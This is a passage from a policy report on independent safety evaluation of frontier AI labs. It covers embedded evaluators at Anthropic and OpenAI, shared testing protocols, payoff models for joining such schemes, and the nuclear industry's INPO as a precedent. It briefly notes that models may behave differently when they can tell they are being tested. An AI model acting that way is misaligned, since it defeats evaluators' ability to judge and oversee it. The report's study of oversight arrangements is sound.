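| What the team can see | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Code, data, training results and unfinished models, for agreed questions and periods |
| Whom it can talk to | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to treat the team as colleagues | Staff on an approved list that OpenAI draws up |
| What the lab can withhold | Customer data, legal advice and, in general, model architecture | Anything covered by technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
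| What the team can publish | Its findings, without prior approval but with narrow redactions | Its conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence it cites |

METR may also complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has cut too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's staff on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal, so readers of its reports should at least learn what it could not check.

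Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get much less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels, with METR alone at the top. Groups at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a question about independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the lab or depend on it financially. But Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. These commercial ties give Accenture reasons to stay on good terms with the lab. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled how to pay for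 independent evaluation.

OpenAI's other assessors have narrower jobs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish its findings.

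Safety researchers complained that this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and thought the assessors were well chosen, but noticed that OpenAI had cited the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman's pledge, and had left out the pledge.

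It was too early in December to judge the programme by its results. Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March 2027, and Transluce's six weeks would run until late December even if its staff had started on the day it announced the pilot.

### How close these come to a shared protocol

| | Same tests | Same conditions | Common public record | All results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Partly | No | No | No |
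| Government institutes | Yes, for the models they choose | Mostly | No | No |
| METR, Epoch AI, ARC Prize | Yes | Mostly | Yes, one for each tester | Mostly, for released models |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | No | The evaluators' findings, with redactions |

Independent testers come closest to a scheme like CMIP, and theirs is the only arrangement that doesn't depend on the labs' consent. But they lack the results that require consent, above all those for unreleased models and for versions without safeguards.

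Embedded evaluators see that part, but their results will be hard to compare across labs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or refute each developer's own safety claims. As with auditing each lab against its own framework, evaluators could confirm a modest claim at one lab and an ambitious one at another.

There is also a good argument that a shared protocol would miss problems that embedded evaluators could find. CMIP examines finished models, and a protocol that copied it would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Apollo had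 an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking an embedded evaluator role at the time, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

METR could run an agreed set of tests on each new Anthropic and OpenAI model, using the same settings, and publish the scores side by side. It already works inside both companies, so the main obstacles are the labs' permission and METR's narrower terms at OpenAI.

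### Why the labs agreed

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented cause of the 2026 pledges. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons and urged every lab to act as if the accident had been its own. The 2025 exercise and the first agreements with the government institutes must have had other causes, because they came before any comparable accident. The attack seems to have changed how much access labs would offer. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's report on GPT-5, and a year later Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR published.

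Rivalry also played a part. Altman matched Amodei's promise within a day, but OpenAI took two months to announce its terms, which were narrower. Labs evidently feel more pressure to match a rival's announcement than its details, which fewer people read. Anthropic had by then filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and some commentators called Amodei's essay marketing. They may be partly right, but a company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to let six outsiders publish damaging findings without its approval.

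Fear of regulation is a more plausible motive for OpenAI than for Anthropic. California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement, citing 80 incidents, but OpenAI must have started negotiating with four assessors well before then. The White House accord is a more likely influence. ITPro thought political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, whereas Mowshowitz wrote that nobody was forcing it to do anything. Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI had no legal obligation, but it had just signed a public promise to the president and had some reason to keep it.

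Anthropic has been asking for regulation. It backed the state transparency laws, and in an earlier essay Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and an agency with the power to block dangerous models (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Anthropic has a commercial reason to go first, because a lab that has already accepted a burden gains if the law imposes the same burden on its competitors, though this doesn't make the proposal insincere.

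The evidence on staff pressure is thinner, although this pressure may matter a good deal. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the companies or the practices, and the story makes Anthropic look good. But the mechanism is plausible, because a few hundred researchers are very hard to replace, and a lab can give up a government contract more easily than it can fix a bad reputation among them with money.

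Employees have also acted in public. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for protection for people who raise safety concerns. The month before, OpenAI had released former employees from agreements not to criticise the company, after an outcry. In 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety, and Alberto credits his resignation with taking the subject into the mainstream. Frontier lab employees also published an open letter, and Mowshowitz (2026) links to it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* when he asks what pacing the frontier means. Amodei doesn't list staff pressure among the things that changed his mind, but a chief executive would have little reason to publicise it.

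Goodwill was probably the main reason for the 2025 exercise. The researchers who ran it wanted better tests, no regulator or customer had asked for it, and it brought neither company much publicity. It was also the smallest commitment, and neither company promised a second round.

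## When joining would pay for a lab

A modelling centre or a lab has a reason to join a shared scheme if it gains more from joining than joining costs. The motives in the earlier sections fit into one condition. Join if

L + R + A + F > C + X

- L is what it learns only by joining, such as what outsiders find wrong with its model. Results that anyone can read don't count.
- R is the effect on its reputation, which can be negative.
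- A is the value of a voice in official assessments that it would lose by staying out.
- F is funding or market access that depends on joining.
- C is the direct cost, beyond what it would have spent anyway.
- X is its commercial exposure, which includes delayed releases, copying and information that helps rivals.

The table applies this to a publicly funded climate centre, a lab whose models are ahead and one whose models are behind. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

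| | L | R | A | F | C | X | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public climate centre | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +7 |
| Leading lab | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Trailing lab | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −5 |

The centre spends a lot relative to its budget but has no sales to lose. A is zero for both labs because assessors can test released models without the labs' consent, and F is zero because no buyer or law yet demands comparable results. Tests cost the labs little. The leading lab gains from a good score, but less than it might, because it already advertises its best results. It also has more that rivals would want to copy.

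The centre's total would stay positive even if some of its scores were somewhat too high. Outside scrutiny is a fairly modest benefit, so 3 for L may be too generous, but with 1 the total would still be +5. If the centre's government stopped paying for CMIP but didn't object to it, the total would be +3. If a hostile government threatened the centre's budget, F could be −4, which would make the total −1. Some American centres came close to that position in 2026.

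Two changes could lead the labs to join. Big buyers or a regulator could make joining a condition of market access, worth 4 to each lab. Or the organisers could report results without ranking the labs. This would set R to zero and, assuming less detailed results reveal less, halve X.

| Arrangement | Leading lab | Trailing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked results, no condition | −1 | −5 |
| Ranked results, F = 4 | +3 | −1 |
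| Unranked results, no condition | −1.5 | −1 |
| Unranked results, F = 4 | +2.5 | +3 |

Both labs join if the buyers' condition is combined with unranked reporting. The buyers' condition alone attracts only the leader, because the trailing lab still expects to lose more from a bad ranking than it would gain from joining. Unranked reporting alone attracts neither lab, and it makes the scheme slightly worse for the leader, which loses 2 points of reputation and reduces its exposure by only 1.5.

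But journalists would quickly turn named scores into a ranking, so to keep reporting unranked, the organisers would probably have to publish only whether each model had crossed agreed thresholds. The public then could not tell which of two models that passed was safer.

### How far the result depends on the numbers

The value of F matters most, and nobody knows what it would be. These are the labs that would join at different values, with everything else unchanged:

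| Value of F | Ranked results | Unranked results |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Neither | Neither |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | Leading lab only | Trailing lab only |
| Between 1.5 and 5 | Leading lab only | Both |
| Above 5 | Both | Both |

Combining the two changes therefore makes sense in a fairly wide range of cases, but not all. If access to customers were valuable enough, even the trailing lab would accept a ranking, and the organisers could publish everything. If the condition were weak, unranked reporting would only change which lab joined.

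The other numbers matter less. If both labs' exposure were twice as high, at 6 and 4, they would still gain 1 and 2 with F at 4 and unranked results. If exposure stayed the same but the trailing lab lost 2 points of reputation by failing a threshold test, it would still gain 1. Paying the labs' direct costs would achieve little, since with C at zero and no condition from buyers, neither lab would gain anything by joining, whether or not results were ranked.

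Swapping L and F leaves the condition unchanged. If members shared something worth an extra 2 points to each, such as warnings about attacks, both labs would join an unranked scheme even without pressure from buyers. The labs already exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, so the scheme would have to offer something new.

The table also assumes that each lab knows how it will do. A lab that thought it was equally likely to lead or trail would expect the average of the two results. With ranked reporting and F at 4, that is +1, so it would join. Organisers should therefore ask labs to commit to several rounds before they see any scores and, unlike MLPerf, shouldn't let them withdraw afterwards. But most labs will have a good idea of where they stand, because they can test one another's released models.

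### Minimum participation rules

So far this report has treated each lab's decision as independent of the others'. But comparing ten models is more useful than comparing two, and a lab that delays a release for testing loses less if its rivals do the same. Under a minimum participation rule, a scheme starts only once a set number of labs have agreed to join, so no lab takes on the burden of a scheme that no others join.

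Under the eight-group rule for CMIP6's specialised projects, WCRP wanted the groups to commit to all of a project's top-priority experiments and to supply the output needed to answer at least one of its scientific questions. More than one group also had to have already run each top-priority experiment, unless it closely resembled an established one. WCRP's *Overview CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs* records that 21 projects won approval in August 2015. CMIP required any group that chose one of them to provide results from all of that project's top-priority experiments.

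A centre in one of these projects could therefore count on having other models to compare with its own. But the rule did little to prevent free-riding, since a centre that didn't take part could still download the results.

Treaties use minimum participation rules to discourage free-riding. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them, but that little is known about how well these rules work.

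No outside authority can force a country to stay in a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members do better inside than out. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1994), concludes that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that what counts as small depends on the problem. The limit is sometimes below three countries and sometimes 200 or more.

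A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that each of five labs loses 1.5 from unranked reporting, the same as the leading lab. Each lab that joins also makes a damaging accident in the industry slightly less likely, which is worth 0.4 to every lab, including those that don't join.

| Labs that join | Each member gets | Each lab outside gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
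| 2 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | +0.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | +0.5 | |

No lab would join alone, but four labs can stay in together. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by staying, so they would leave too, and the first lab would end up with nothing. The fifth lab stays out because it gets 1.6 outside and would get only 0.5 inside.

If the scheme starts only when all five labs have joined, the fifth lab can no longer get 1.6 by staying out. Each lab has to choose between 0.5 and no scheme, so all five sign.

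The number of labs that would stay in the scheme depends on how much each lab's joining helps the others. If that benefit were 0.8 instead of 0.4, two labs would be enough for members to gain, and a third would prefer to stay out. Full membership would give all five labs 2.5 each, so free-riding does more damage when cooperation is worth more.

Labs must believe the rule will be applied. If the fifth lab refused to sign, the other four could still gain a little by going ahead, so they might waive the rule. A lab that expected this would refuse to sign. Organisers can make a waiver less likely by writing the rule into a contract or having a public body apply it.

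A minimum participation rule can't help a lab that would do worse with everyone in the scheme than with no scheme. If each lab's joining were worth only 0.2, full membership would leave all five at −0.5, and no threshold would change that. The trailing lab has the same problem under ranked reporting, because it starts at −5 and five members would add only 2. If the rule required all five labs to join, that lab's refusal would stop the scheme for the others. Organisers would first have to raise its payoff through a buyers' condition, unranked reporting or both.

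Thresholds are most useful where a lab would join if it knew enough others would. Economists call this a coordination game. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that people in experiments are likely to cooperate in such games, especially if they can talk and see what the others do. Cooperation tends to collapse when players don't know how much cooperation is needed to avoid disaster. Organisers of a testing scheme can at least tell labs how many members the scheme needs, because they set that number themselves.

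The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, combined a threshold with a penalty for staying out. It could take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of its success to the threat of trade restrictions against countries that didn't join, a threat that works in the same way as F. An AI scheme could also copy the consumption clause. Eight small developers could satisfy a rule like CMIP6's without any leading lab joining, so the rule would need to require a minimum share of the market or name particular labs.

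### How nuclear operators came to police one another

Labs benefit from one another's safety if the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident. American nuclear operators learned this from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a backlash from the public and regulators that hurt the whole industry's profits and slowed its expansion. The operators realised that they were "hostages of each other". The standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, draws on more than 100 interviews to describe how they transformed their safety practices.

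They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered it as a model for oil companies and described its inspections. About 20 inspectors spend two weeks at each site every two years, with several more weeks of preparation and review. A third of them are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only.

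INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose site has a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At a dinner with a larger audience, INPO names only the sites with a 1.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, operators have a financial reason to earn good grades, because their mutual insurer charges less for sites with better ones. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and the commission found that none had ever tried. INPO also reports serious problems to the federal regulator, which can close a plant. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, inspectors found employees asleep on the job. The regulator shut the plant, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and in 1988 several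 top executives lost their jobs.

INPO closely resembles the combined arrangement in the worked example. The insurer supplies F, and customers never learn the grades, so a utility doesn't lose sales over a bad one. Members also gain directly, because a safer plant runs more reliably. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

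Shared blame explains why the utilities wanted INPO to exist, but not why each of them joined, since a careless utility would have benefited from the others' care without joining. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a presentation by a former head of INPO, lists an ultimatum that made membership mandatory among the reasons INPO worked.

Shared liability hadn't been enough either. Trout notes that since 1975 federal law had required every operator to help pay for a very large accident at any plant, but only after the accident. The operators set up INPO and their own insurer only after they had been through a real accident and begun paying premiums in advance. Trout works for a company that insures AI products and favours compulsory insurance for AI developers, but the sequence of events is clear enough.

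The chemical industry provides a less encouraging case. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, in India, it launched a safety programme called Responsible Care. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that an accident at one company used to push down the share prices of others with related operations, and that this effect became much weaker once the programme began. But King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of Responsible Care were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. A joint scheme can apparently repair an industry's reputation without making its members behave better, which is a good reason to insist that an AI scheme publish results.

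### Shared blame among AI labs

The labs had a shared accident in July 2026, the Hugging Face attack. They responded somewhat as the utilities had, by opening themselves to outside evaluators. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a mostly industry-funded organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. Sam Altman explained his support in terms of shared reputation. When there is any implication that some in the industry might "not do the right thing", he said, "that's when people get very scared".

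The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were already in talks when Amodei published his essay. By 28 September the plan was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

The labs take as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, so F is the value of their whole business. A voluntary body would not have that power over a lab. Giving it that power would also strengthen the objection of Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, who accuses the biggest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has an obvious interest, but he is right to ask who would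 write the rules. If three companies wrote the tests and buyers then required everyone to pass them, the three could favour their own models.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on competition. Ellis points out that the utilities served separate regions, used almost identical technology and had no secrets to protect. A household near Three Mile Island couldn't switch to a utility with a better safety record, but AI customers can switch the same day, so a lab may gain from a rival's accident as well as suffer from it. Suppose an accident at one lab harms a rival by 10 points through stricter regulation and public distrust, but sends it customers worth 8. The rival's net loss is only 2, and if it were zero, the rival would have no reason to help prevent the accident.

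Competition would also make INPO's inspections hard to copy, since a lab would be unlikely to let a rival's engineers examine its unreleased models. Using evaluators from outside the industry, such as METR, would avoid this problem.

The oil companies are a closer match to the labs, because they compete and guard their technology. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recognised that trade secrets and competition law would make an INPO for oil more difficult, but still recommended one. It insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. But in 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety as part of the institute.

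Even INPO is having trouble with newcomers. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit. INPO was in discussions with many other developers, and most of the newcomers were years from producing electricity, so they may yet join. Until they have plants, they have no operating reputation to protect, but an accident at one of their reactors would hurt every utility that had spent decades in the scheme. AI has the same problem with new developers, and a new lab can start selling a model much sooner than a new company can start a reactor.
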